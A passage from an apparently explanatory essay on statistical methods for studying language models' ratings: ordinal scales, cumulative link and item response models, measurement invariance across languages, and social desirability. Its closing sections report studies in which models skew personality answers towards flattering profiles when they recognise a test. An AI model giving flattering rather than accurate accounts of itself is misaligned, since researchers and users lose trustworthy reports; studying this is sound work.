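Liddell and Kruschke then generated ratings from known latent distributions and thresholds, and compared the average ratings with the latent averages. They found false alarms, missed effects and reversals, in which the group with the lower latent average had the higher average rating. These errors arise when groups differ in how much they vary, as models and people usually do.

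Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 0 to 4 are evenly spaced at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so that the gaps really are equal. People disagree a great deal about an act, and three models hardly vary from run to run:

| Respondents | Latent average | Latent standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.23 |
| Model A | 4.0 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Model B | 3.3 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
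| Model C | 3.7 | 0.25 | 3.79 |

Model A has the same latent average as people but seems to judge the act more harshly by three quarters of a point. Models B and C are both more lenient than people, but B seems to agree with them and C seems harsher. As in the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, disagreement has moved the human average away from the end of the scale. A basic cumulative link model would not solve this problem, because it assumes that people and the language model have equal spread. The comparison needs the extended version, which estimates a separate spread for each.

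Combining several items does not remove the distortion either. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) recommends scales of at least four items, because random errors in single answers tend to cancel out. But the distortion in the table is systematic. If people vary more than the model on every item, all the human averages move towards the middle, and so does their total. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not reduce the errors.

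Average ratings are especially likely to mislead about interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else. A typical example is the claim that a prompt changes a model's judgments of disloyalty more than its judgments of cruelty. With the same thresholds and a latent standard deviation of 1, a prompt that raised the latent wrongness of every act by 1 would raise the average rating of a moderately bad act (latent position 2) from 2.00 to 2.93, and that of a very bad act (latent position 4) from 3.62 to 3.93. The effect looks three times as large for the milder act only because the very bad act's average rating was already close to the top of the scale.

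Domingue et al. (2022) show the same for interaction studies generally, where a statistical model that does not fit the outcome's distribution can produce false positives. More data make this error worse because the false interaction becomes more clearly significant. An interaction is much safer to infer when the effect changes direction. If a prompt raised ratings of disloyalty and lowered ratings of cruelty at every cut, no relabelling of the scale could make the two effects alike.

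### How often does it change the conclusion?

Defenders of ordinary methods point to studies since the 1930s in which t-tests and related methods gave sound results even with data that violated their assumptions. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, found that these methods work well with the non-normal distributions of rating scales. They lose a modest amount of statistical power, but samples about 25% larger would make up for it. In *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, an analysis of real survey answers, ordinary and rank-based tests led to practically the same conclusions. The paper attributes this to the groups being large and having similar distributions.

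The two sides are partly answering different questions. Robustness studies mostly measure how often a test reports a difference between averages when there is none. Liddell and Kruschke ask whether a real difference between average ratings reflects a difference in latent positions. An ordinary test that rarely reports a false difference between averages can still mislead about latent positions.

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* reviews the early work on robustness and notes that the results probably don't hold when groups differ in both size and spread. Comparing ten answers from a model with those of several hundred people is such a case. Versions of the t-test that allow for unequal spread correct the error rate, but the averages remain distorted. Jamieson (2004), who opposes treating ordinal data as interval, adds that ratings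 are often skewed or polarised, so they can violate a test's assumptions even if the gaps between scale points are equal.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Some comments contained a fallacy, and labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI or a mixture of both. People rated fallacious comments about 3.4 when the label named a human, with or without AI assistance, and 2.4 to 2.6 otherwise. The labels hardly affected the language models' ratings. Linear regression, which treats ratings as ordinary numbers, and cumulative link regression, which uses only their order, gave the same conclusions for both people and language models.

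The conditions favoured agreement between the two methods. The human effect was close to a full point, and the models' average ratings of the comments were between about 1.9 and 3.9, away from the ends of the scale. In one of the interactions, the difference between the models also changed direction, with Gemini rating sound comments higher than GPT-5.2 did but fallacious ones lower. The agreement is less reassuring for the models' ratings of their own confidence, because Gemini's averages were between 4.5 and 4.7, where a further increase would be hard to detect with either method.

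Syiem and Velloso found that the methods gave different results when they reanalysed a virtual-reality study in which people learned to assemble a puzzle, either by doing it or by watching an avatar. The original analysis of variance, which compares several averages at once, found no differences in workload. The cumulative link models found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = .019) and more stress (p = .037) than those who did the task.

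This is weak evidence that the ordinal method is more sensitive. Nine workload ratings and three comparisons for each make 27 tests, of which one or two would be significant by chance. The original analysis also tested all four groups together, which is a different question from whether two of them differ. For physical demand, Syiem and Velloso's rank-based test of the two groups found no significant difference.

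According to *Ordinal Models*, no one knows how often the two approaches lead to different conclusions in practice. Fitting both takes little effort, so researchers may as well do it. If the results differ, the first things to check are the spread of the ratings and their distance from the ends of the scale.

A non-parametric test may still assume equal gaps between ratings. In 94 papers on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data made this assumption, including 154 non-parametric tests. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, is a natural choice when a model rates the same acts under two prompts, but it ranks the differences between paired ratings, so it treats a change from 0 to 2 as larger than a change from 3 to 4.

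### When a model hardly varies

Models often give nearly all their ratings at one or two points on the scale. If both conditions use only the same two points, the spacing between scale points cannot affect the comparison, because there is only one gap. The researcher can report the share of ratings at the higher point.

Other patterns of answers make cumulative link models hard to estimate. In one of Syiem and Velloso's examples, the software estimated only seven of the ten thresholds on an 11-point scale, because some points on the scale never appeared in the data. If a language model rates every act 4 under one prompt and 3 or lower under another, a larger coefficient for the prompt always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. A Bayesian version with a prior that favours moderate effects gives a finite estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior, so a table of the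 raw answers is more informative.

Low temperature creates a different problem. Suppose a model gives 55% probability to "3" and 45% to "2", and a trivial change of wording reverses the two probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model answers 3 every time with the first wording and 2 every time with the second. The average answer drops by a full point, although the probability-weighted average drops only from 2.55 to 2.45. A t-test divides the difference by a measure of the variation in the answers, which is zero here, so the test is undefined. With one stray answer among hundreds, the difference would be overwhelmingly significant.

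Averages over token probabilities avoid this jump, but they still assume equal gaps. Suppose one model gives all its probability to "3" (very wrong), and another gives 50% to "2", 10% to "3" and 40% to "4" (extremely wrong). Their scores are 3.0 and 2.9. If "extremely wrong" is really two steps above "very wrong", the second model's score becomes 3.3 and the order reverses. The scores are weighted averages of the same five labels, even though the decimals make them look like measurements on a continuous scale. Keeping the full probabilities and comparing the shares above each cut is better. For a fixed prompt these shares involve no sampling error, so if one model has the larger share above one cut and the smaller share above another, sampling error can't be the reason.

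### A thousand samples are not a thousand respondents

At ordinary sampling temperatures, a researcher can collect a thousand ratings from one model in minutes. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the usual formula gives a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 0.5 ÷ √1000, or about 0.016 points. This figure doesn't include how much the average would change if the question were worded differently.

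If a study uses several wordings equally often, the standard error is

√(variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings + variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

Suppose the averages under different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, similar to the variation Huang, Jiao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's personality scores. With one wording and a thousand runs, the standard error is 0.35, more than twenty times what it would be if the answers were treated as independent. The thousand answers give an estimate about as precise as three answers that each used a different wording. Ten wordings with a hundred runs each would use the same number of runs and reduce the standard error to 0.11.

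The same reasoning applies to items and models. A thousand ratings that one model gives to the girl in the school play are little evidence about how it rates harm in general and no evidence about other models. Those thousand runs share the same weights, so they are not equivalent to a sample of a thousand people with different upbringings and opinions.

Statistical models handle this with random effects, which treat the items or prompts in a study as a sample from a larger set and estimate how much that set varies. For ratings by several models, the latent position becomes

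latent position = condition + item + prompt + model + run + remaining variation

A cumulative link model with random effects is called a cumulative link mixed model. Syiem and Velloso fitted one to 90 ratings of physical effort, three from each of 30 people who had exercised with different screen stands. The people differed by a standard deviation of 1.37 on the latent scale, while the largest effect of the stands was 0.76. The model could separate differences between people from the effects of the stands because each person had tried every stand.

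The random effects a study needs depend on its design and on how far its conclusions are meant to generalise. Items almost always need a random effect, because researchers are rarely interested only in the particular vignettes used. Prompts need one if the conclusion is meant to hold beyond a single wording. Runs need one only when several ratings come from the same conversation, because those ratings may drift together. If each rating comes from a fresh conversation, the remaining variation already includes differences between runs.

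The effect of a condition may vary between items. A new prompt, for example, might raise ratings of some acts and lower ratings of others. If a study shows every item under both prompts, its analysis should let the effect differ between items. An analysis that treats the shift as equal for every act will usually overstate the precision of the average shift. The same applies when the effect differs between models.

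Models are the hardest to treat as a sample. Three are too few to estimate how much models vary, and successive releases from one company are hardly independent. With so few models, it is more honest to estimate a separate effect for each and limit the conclusion to those tested.

### What a better analysis cannot settle

Suppose a careful mixed model estimates that one language model rates acts 0.5 higher than another on the latent scale. The probability of each answer depends only on τₖ − βx, so raising the latent position by 0.5 gives the same probabilities as lowering every threshold by 0.5. The higher-rating language model may find the acts more wrong, or it may use the words "very wrong" more readily. The ratings and the odds ratio would be the same in both cases.

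A preference for high digits has the same effect. Qwen3-8B mostly failed the attention check on the Norwegian questionnaire once the numbering was reversed, yet its answers could still produce a precise coefficient with a tiny p-value. The cumulative link model would describe its preference for certain digits without assuming equal gaps between ratings. To learn whether the coefficient reflects a moral judgment, a researcher needs items on which a moral judgment and a preference for certain digits would lead to different answers.

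## What do item response models add, and what do they need?

A cumulative link mixed model allows some acts to draw higher ratings than others, but in its basic form it assumes that every item reflects the construct equally well. Few questionnaires meet that assumption. A rating of the girl in the school play may reveal more about a respondent's concern about harm than a rating of a man who forgets his mother's birthday, because the second rating also depends on views about loyalty and manners. Item response theory (IRT) models estimate how closely each item tracks the construct, along with the respondents' latent positions.

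The simplest useful version handles answers of two kinds, such as right and wrong or agree and disagree. In the two-parameter logistic model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for tests of people who work with AI, the probability of the higher answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's latent position and b is the item's difficulty, the position at which both answers are equally likely. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. When θ goes from half a unit below b to half a unit above it, the probability rises from 27% to 73% if a is 2, but only from 44% to 56% if a is 0.5.

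The information an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), so when P is 50%, one item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as sixteen items with a discrimination of 0.5. The standard error of a latent position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

### From two answers to a rating scale

The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends this to ordered ratings by giving each item several thresholds. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), which applies it to answers from the World Values Survey, writes it as

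P(rating ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

This is a cumulative link model in which every item has its own thresholds and its own slope.

If the item about the girl in the school play had a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1 (invented values), a respondent at θ = 0.5 would have a 73% chance of rating her behaviour 3 or higher and a 27% chance of rating it 4. The chance of a rating of exactly 3 would therefore be 46%.

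Wachter and colleagues, whose study comes up below, used a different extension, the generalised partial credit model that Eiji Muraki published in 1992. It compares only neighbouring ratings:

P(k, given that the rating is k − 1 or k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

To turn these comparisons into probabilities, one gives the lowest rating a weight of 1, multiplies by e^(a(θ − bₖ)) at each step up the scale, and divides every weight by their total. With the same numbers for the item and respondent, the two models give different results:

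| Rating | Graded response | Generalised partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 22% | 21% |
| 3 | 46% | 57% |
| 4 | 27% | 21% |

A threshold of 0 therefore means something different in each model, and researchers can't use estimates from one in the other. The graded response model requires the thresholds to rise in order. In the partial credit model, they can come out of order, which happens when some rating is never the most likely one at any latent position, as it might be if language models tended to jump from 2 straight to 4.

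### The same average, different positions

A second item, the forgotten birthday, has the same thresholds but a discrimination of only 0.5. Model A rates the girl's laughter 4 and the forgotten birthday 2. Model B rates the laughter 2 and the birthday 4. Both average 3, but under the graded response model, the latent positions that best fit their answers are 1.93 for A and −0.29 for B.

The reason is clearest in the partial credit model, where the estimated position depends only on the sum of the ratings, each weighted by its item's discrimination. That sum is 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 for model A and 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 for model B. Model A's sum is higher because it gave its high rating to the item that is more informative about concern for harm.

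Two items are far too few to rely on. The standard errors of these positions are about 1.3 and 0.8, so the gap of 2.2 could easily be due to chance.

The weights also have to differ for IRT to change how respondents rank. Song and Hong used a Rasch model, in which all items share one discrimination, so two respondents who answer the same items and reach the same total always get the same latent position. The model still provides thresholds and standard errors, but it ranks respondents exactly as the total does.

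*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows how far averages and latent positions can diverge in real data. Takayama and Shimizu analysed the results of 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On the government and politics questions, models with similar average scores had different estimated abilities. When ability was plotted against average score, the models formed separate bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. The bands nearly merged when the questions were weighted by discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this doesn't prove the family differences were unreal, because the estimation method forces ability to follow the weighted average.

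### Wachter and colleagues' political statements

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, made an early attempt to apply IRT to a model's opinions. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy and had eight experts and peers review them. They also further trained GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 3.2 1B to make a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each. All six models responded to the statements in free text, and another language model, Mistral Small, sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

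The analysis had two stages. A two-parameter model estimated how likely a model was to decline an item:

P(declines) = e^(a(θ − b)) ÷ (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

For the responses that took a position, a generalised partial credit model then estimated how far left or right they were:

P(next category, given one of two neighbours) = e^(a(θ − bₖ)) ÷ (1 + e^(a(θ − bₖ)))

The preprint has a minus sign in both denominators, which must be an error because it would make the probability negative whenever θ exceeded b. It also conditions the second formula on an answer having reached "at least" the lower category, but the partial credit model compares only two adjacent categories. Wachter and colleagues fitted the models with a standard software package, so these errors probably didn't affect the results.

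The unmodified GPT-3.5 declined to take a side 92.6% of the time and the unmodified Llama 55.0%, compared with 0.4% to 12.6% for the four retrained versions. When the unmodified models did answer, they scored between their left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Wachter and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

Separating refusals from opinions improves on questionnaires that force an answer. The conclusion about ideology is weaker, because GPT-3.5 took a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run and may have been selective about which ones. A model that scores between one trained to be left-wing and one trained to be right-wing could also be well to the left or right of the average voter. The refusal rates depend on how Mistral Small classifies cautious answers such as "there are good arguments for this",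 which might count as mild agreement or as no answer.

The sample is the larger problem. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a study needs at least five times as many respondents as items, and they had 630 rows for 105 items. But those rows came from only six models, each of which answered the items 105 times. The estimated discriminations mainly reflect which statements separated the left-trained from the right-trained versions, and with other training texts, different statements might have separated them.

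### Prompts as items, texts as respondents

A study with too few models can treat something else as the respondents. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges, which are language models that score the quality of texts or images. In its graded response model, the respondents are the texts or images, and there can be many of them because a judge can score hundreds of texts. The items are four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but a text or image has the same latent quality under all four.

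Choi and colleagues then calculated two figures. For prompt consistency, they measured how much latent quality varied among texts with the same score, and compared this spread across the four prompts. They accepted a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of up to 0.10. The second figure was

reliability = variance of estimated qualities ÷ (that variance + average estimation error)

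where the estimation error is a variance too, and they required at least 0.70.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not for their coherence, where its coefficient of variation was 0.29. Judges of images had high reliabilities, from 0.80 to 0.96, but their coefficients of variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, they lowered GPT-4o's coefficient from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.01. But for GPT-4o mini, adding the reasoning raised it from 0.21 to 0.47. Using five scale points instead of three raised GPT-4o's reliability on the same criterion from 0.57 to 0.95, which makes sense because a scale with more thresholds provides more information.

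The high reliabilities may be inflated. IRT assumes local independence, which means that once θ is known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Four nearly identical prompts are unlikely to meet this condition. If a judge overrates long summaries, it will do so under all four, and the IRT estimate of a long summary's latent quality will include that error.

The same design would suit moral vignettes, with acts in place of texts. A study of one model and a few hundred acts would show whether the model ranks the acts consistently when the wording changes. It couldn't show whether that model gives more weight to harm than another model does.

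### What the estimates depend on

Comparing values between models again requires many different models. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well. They advise researchers to simulate data from their fitted item response model and check whether the analysis recovers the parameters used in the simulation. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Repeated queries made each answer less noisy but did not add respondents.

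*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) provides weak evidence that a dozen models can be enough to estimate item difficulty. It estimated difficulties for several mathematics and coding tests from 12 models, then repeated the estimates leaving out each model in turn. The new estimates correlated at least .97 on average with the originals, but each new set used 11 of the same 12 models. If difficulty were a simple average of independent results, the expected correlation would be √(11/12), or about .96, even if the items did not truly differ in difficulty. A better test would estimate the difficulties from two separate groups of models.

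Item response models also have trouble with items on which all respondents agree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that when an item is too easy or too hard to separate language models, its estimated difficulty drifts towards infinity. The same would happen with a vignette that every model rated 4. Questions about obvious wrongs, which make up most moral questionnaires, may therefore provide little information about how models differ.

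Short questionnaires limit how accurately respondents' latent positions can be estimated. *Parameter Recovery with Marginal Maximum Likelihood and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation* (2018) simulated the generalised partial credit model with 5, 10 and 20 items, and the estimates of latent positions became clearly more accurate with each increase. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six items per foundation, close to the shortest length simulated.

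Those items also have to measure one thing. Takayama and Shimizu measured how much of the variation in answers a single dimension explained. It explained 64% in high school psychology and 26% in abstract algebra, where a second dimension explained nearly as much. Morality would probably resemble the algebra case, since a model can rate cruelty harshly and disrespect leniently. Researchers can instead fit several dimensions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), for example, fitted a five-dimensional graded response model to personality ratings and a Thurstonian model to choices between statements.

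The graded response model also assumes that agreement only rises as the latent position rises, which isn't true for some moral statements. "A fine is the right punishment for cruelty to animals" could draw disagreement both from people who don't care about animals and from people who want prison sentences. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) discusses models in which agreement can peak in the middle and fall on both sides.

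The latent scale has no natural zero or unit. The probabilities stay the same if we add 1 to every latent position and threshold, or if we double every position and threshold and halve every discrimination. Researchers therefore set the zero and unit by convention, often by giving the respondents an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A position of 1.93 then means well above this group's average, and the same model could be below average in a study with different models.

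This also limits what Choi and colleagues can learn about strict judges. They fitted the model to each judge separately, each time assuming that text quality has a standard normal distribution. If a judge scored every text one point lower, its estimated thresholds would mostly rise while the latent qualities stayed the same, so its strictness would hardly show. To compare positions across studies or dates, a researcher needs either shared items with fixed parameters or a single analysis of all the data.

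### When the latent position is mostly bias

An item response model estimates whatever makes answers rise and fall together, which need not be the construct. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models on personality questionnaires to a bias towards one side of the scale. If all the items are forward-keyed, the estimated latent position is essentially the sum of trait and bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, even an error-free estimate of that sum would correlate with the trait at only about .32 to .44 (√0.10 to √0.19).

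Reverse-keyed items don't solve the problem by themselves. When the bias varies more than the trait, forward-keyed items correlate negatively with flipped reverse-keyed ones, and the bias becomes the main dimension in the answers. A plain IRT model would then give the forward-keyed items positive discriminations and the flipped items negative ones. If the software allows only positive discriminations, it may push those of one group towards zero, which in effect drops those items. The result could be worse than a simple average over a balanced questionnaire, in which the bias cancels.

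The remedy is to give the bias its own place in the model:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(keying × aθ + δ − cₖ)))

δ is the respondent's tendency to give high ratings, and cₖ is the item's threshold on this scale. Keying is +1 or −1, and the ratings are not reverse-scored first. On the MFQ and the moral vignettes, which have no reverse-keyed items, θ and δ shift every rating in the same direction, so they can hardly be separated using the data.

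### Do items work alike for people and models?

A comparison between groups requires measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which goes back to William Meredith:

F(x | θ, group) = F(x | θ)

F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once we know a respondent's latent position, also knowing their group should not help us predict their answers.

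Psychologists usually test this in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in each group. Metric invariance means that the items also have the same loadings, which correspond to discriminations in item response models. Comparing the groups' average positions requires the thresholds to match as well.

Psychologists say an item shows differential item functioning when people from different groups who have the same position on the trait tend to answer it differently. Suppose language models call things "very wrong" more readily than people do, so that all four of their thresholds for the vignette about the girl in the school play are 0.5 lower. A person and a model who are both at 0.5 would then give it average ratings of 2.95 and 3.36. If this happened only on that vignette, researchers could detect it because the model's ratings of the others would match those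 of a person at 0.5. If it happened on every vignette, they couldn't distinguish it from a stronger concern about harm. Tests for differential item functioning therefore need some items that work the same way in both groups, and researchers have to justify their choice of those items.

A single model's repeated answers barely differ, so they can't serve as a group of respondents. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found too little variation for a factor analysis when its models answered as themselves and the prompt stayed the same. It instead collected 100 questionnaires per setting, either by assigning personas or by fixing the model's answer to the first question. In human data, the questionnaire's 60 items form five blocks, one for each personality trait. None of the three models reproduced these blocks in any setting. Only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed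 from reverse-keyed items, and only to a limited degree.

Newer models come closer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had four models answer personality questionnaires as particular people, with prompts that ranged from a little personal information to a rich record of each person's earlier answers. On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five groups of items with every type of prompt, and the other three models did so with some. But no comparison with people reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and these were often stronger in the simulated answers. The models seem to group the items correctly but to answer the items within a group too consistently. On the second questionnaire, even the human answers didn't form five clean groups, so simulated answers that depart from the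 theory can still resemble people's answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that every model they used to simulate employees separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than the real employees did.

Most of these tests concern models that play other people, and none covers judgments of acts. They show that researchers can't assume invariance, but not whether it holds for a model that answers as itself when rating acts.

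### The same questionnaire in three languages

Translation raises the same issue within one model. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This online questionnaire uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered every statement four times per language, in separate calls and without a persona.

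All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five switched places between English and either of the other languages, depending on the axis. Some of these pairs, though not all, were nearly tied in English, so their order meant little to begin with. On the economic axis, all four reversals between English and Spanish came from Mistral Large, which moved from the rightmost position to the leftmost. GPT-3.5 moved furthest overall, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French on that axis.

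A poor translation could produce such shifts, so the researchers made new Spanish and French versions with the translation program DeepL. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's shift to the left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.7 to 1.2 points and was no longer robust.

Paraphrasing the statements within each language changed the results more. GPT-3.5 had moved 2.1 points to the right in Spanish with the original wording, but that shift disappeared with the paraphrase. In English, the paraphrase moved four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic axis, which is as large as many of the differences between languages. The researchers collected the two sets of answers at different times, so the wording may not account for all of that change.

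As Levy Yeyati and colleagues say, this is not a full test of measurement invariance. They used the questionnaire's fixed scoring weights and estimated no latent positions, so they can't tell whether the models' positions changed or the items worked differently. Not all studies find such differences. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe one by Weeber and colleagues, in which six models gave much the same answers to 239 statements from voting advice websites in five European languages. Those models had first passed a screening for robust answers, which may partly explain the contrast.

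*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which translated versions of the same item produced scores 5% to 20% apart, which gives a rough idea of how much translation could affect scores on moral questionnaires. It is useful to compare paraphrases within each language as well, because a difference between English and Arabic MFQ scores means little if two English wordings differ as much.

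### Replace human tests or adapt them?

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which has no pulse even though the monitor may display a number. Psychologists chose and calibrated the items for a particular human population, and a score has no established meaning outside it. Humanlike scores are also weak evidence that a test works for a model. Human averages on personality scales are often near the midpoint, and a model that gives every item the same answer also scores near the midpoint on a questionnaire with reverse-keyed items.

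*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) takes the more optimistic view that researchers can adapt human tests if they check reliability and construct validity again for models. It also uses prompts built from 104 trait adjectives to set a personality trait to one of nine levels, and treats the resulting changes in scores as further evidence of validity. These changes show that the answers depend on something other than the prompt's layout. But a model told to be "extremely talkative" can agree that it talks a lot even if it has no particular level of extraversion without that instruction.

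Both sides want new evidence before anyone interprets a score, but they disagree on whether human constructs are a sensible place to start. Sühr and colleagues have a good case on personality, because a trait such as anxiety may have no counterpart in a model. Judgments of acts seem easier to adapt, since people and models can read the same vignette. Users also have reason to care whether a model treats cruelty as worse than rudeness, whatever goes on inside it.

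A questionnaire written for models would avoid items about parties and national pride, but it would still need a suitable sample of respondents. Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody knows what such a sample would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, most of them variants of a few originals, and new releases keep changing the population. Until researchers agree on a sample, they can at least publish the item parameters, including the sign of every discrimination, and list the models used to estimate them. Readers could then check whether the reverse-keyed items have the expected sign.

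## Do models answer to look good, and do other answer formats help?

If a model agrees with forward-keyed items and disagrees with reverse-keyed ones, it is evidently responding to what they mean. But it may still give the answers that others will probably approve of rather than the ones that describe how it really behaves. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding.

Tests of whether people answer to look good consist of flattering claims that few people can truthfully make. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." Someone who agrees with many such claims is probably trying to look good. The inference is weaker for a chatbot, which may well concede a mistake whenever a user points one out.

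Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancels a lean towards agreement, but not this habit. A wish to look caring raises agreement with "I sympathise with others' feelings" and lowers agreement with "Other people's problems don't interest me", just as real concern for others would. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the pull towards the desirable end, D, always appears together with the trait:

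answer = midpoint + keying × (trait + D − midpoint) + bias + noise

Suppose a model has a trait level of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, no bias, and a D of 0.8, meaning it shifts its answers by 0.8 toward what looks good. It will average 4.3 on the forward items and 1.7 on the reverse ones. The formulas for separating trait from bias then give a trait of 4.3, which is 0.8 too high, and a bias of 0, so they don't reveal the error. To detect D, a researcher has to vary how much the situation rewards a good impression and check whether the answers change.

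### More questions, more flattering answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to eight models, all of them now old, in batches ranging from 1 to 20 questions. They started a new conversation for each batch.

When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, it scored close to the middle of the five-point scale, at 3.25 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism. When it answered 20 at a time, it scored 4.20 and 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved 0.82 points in the desirable direction, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Going from 1 question at a time to 10 moved GPT-4's scores by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

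Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the prompt announced a personality test, GPT-4's answers shifted even with a single question, about as much as they did with five unannounced ones. An effort to keep answers consistent might explain a shift when the model sees several items, but not when it sees only one.

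Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, explains only part of the shift. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points when the researchers worded every item in the forward direction and by 0.37 points when they reversed every item. Acquiescence that grew with the number of questions would raise the first figure and lower the second, so their average, about 0.57 points, is a fair estimate of the shift without it.

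It is less clear which of GPT-4's profiles to believe. The 20-question answers are more flattering, but the single-question answers are near the midpoint, like the trait scores in Meyer and colleagues' study. They may hardly depend on the items, and if so, they are no better as a baseline than the 20-question answers.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents compare statements instead of rating each one. If two statements are equally flattering, a respondent who wants to look good has no reason to prefer either.

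*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, a February 2026 study, built such a questionnaire for personality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 100 statements thirty times, on a scale from 1 to 9, for how desirable they would be in an adult. The two models' average ratings correlated .99 with each other, and in a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated .95 with human ones. The researchers dropped two statements about voting, then used an optimisation program to select 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The program first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, which came to 0.18 points. The average gap was 0.03. For example, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07.

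Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families then answered as 50 invented characters, whose traits the prompt described with adjectives preceded by phrases such as "extremely" or "a bit". The models filled in the questionnaire as each character in two formats. In the Likert format, they rated each of the 60 statements on a seven-point scale. In the graded forced-choice format, they compared two statements at a time on a seven-point scale from "left statement much more accurate" to "right statement much more accurate". They used each format both when told to be as honest as possible and when told to "fake good" by making a really good impression.

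The researchers measured faking as

effect = average change in trait score ÷ standard deviation of the changes across characters

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive number always meant a more desirable profile. Nine models and five traits give 45 effects. With Likert ratings, all 45 were positive and statistically significant. With forced choice, only 4 were significant.

The 41 non-significant effects are not necessarily zero. With 50 characters and a correction for this many tests, an effect has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant. The researchers regard only effects up to 0.2 as negligible, so the count of 4 could miss some faking that matters.

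### How comparisons become scores

The simplest way to score a forced-choice test is to give a point to the trait that the preferred statement represents. Every respondent's points then add up to the same total, and psychologists call such scores ipsative. A model that cares a great deal about both fairness and loyalty would get the same scores as one that cares little about either, if both put fairness slightly ahead. These raw scores show which traits a respondent favors over others, but not whether one respondent cares more about a trait than another respondent does.

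The February 2026 study instead used a Thurstonian item response model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each statement has a utility, meaning how well it fits the respondent:

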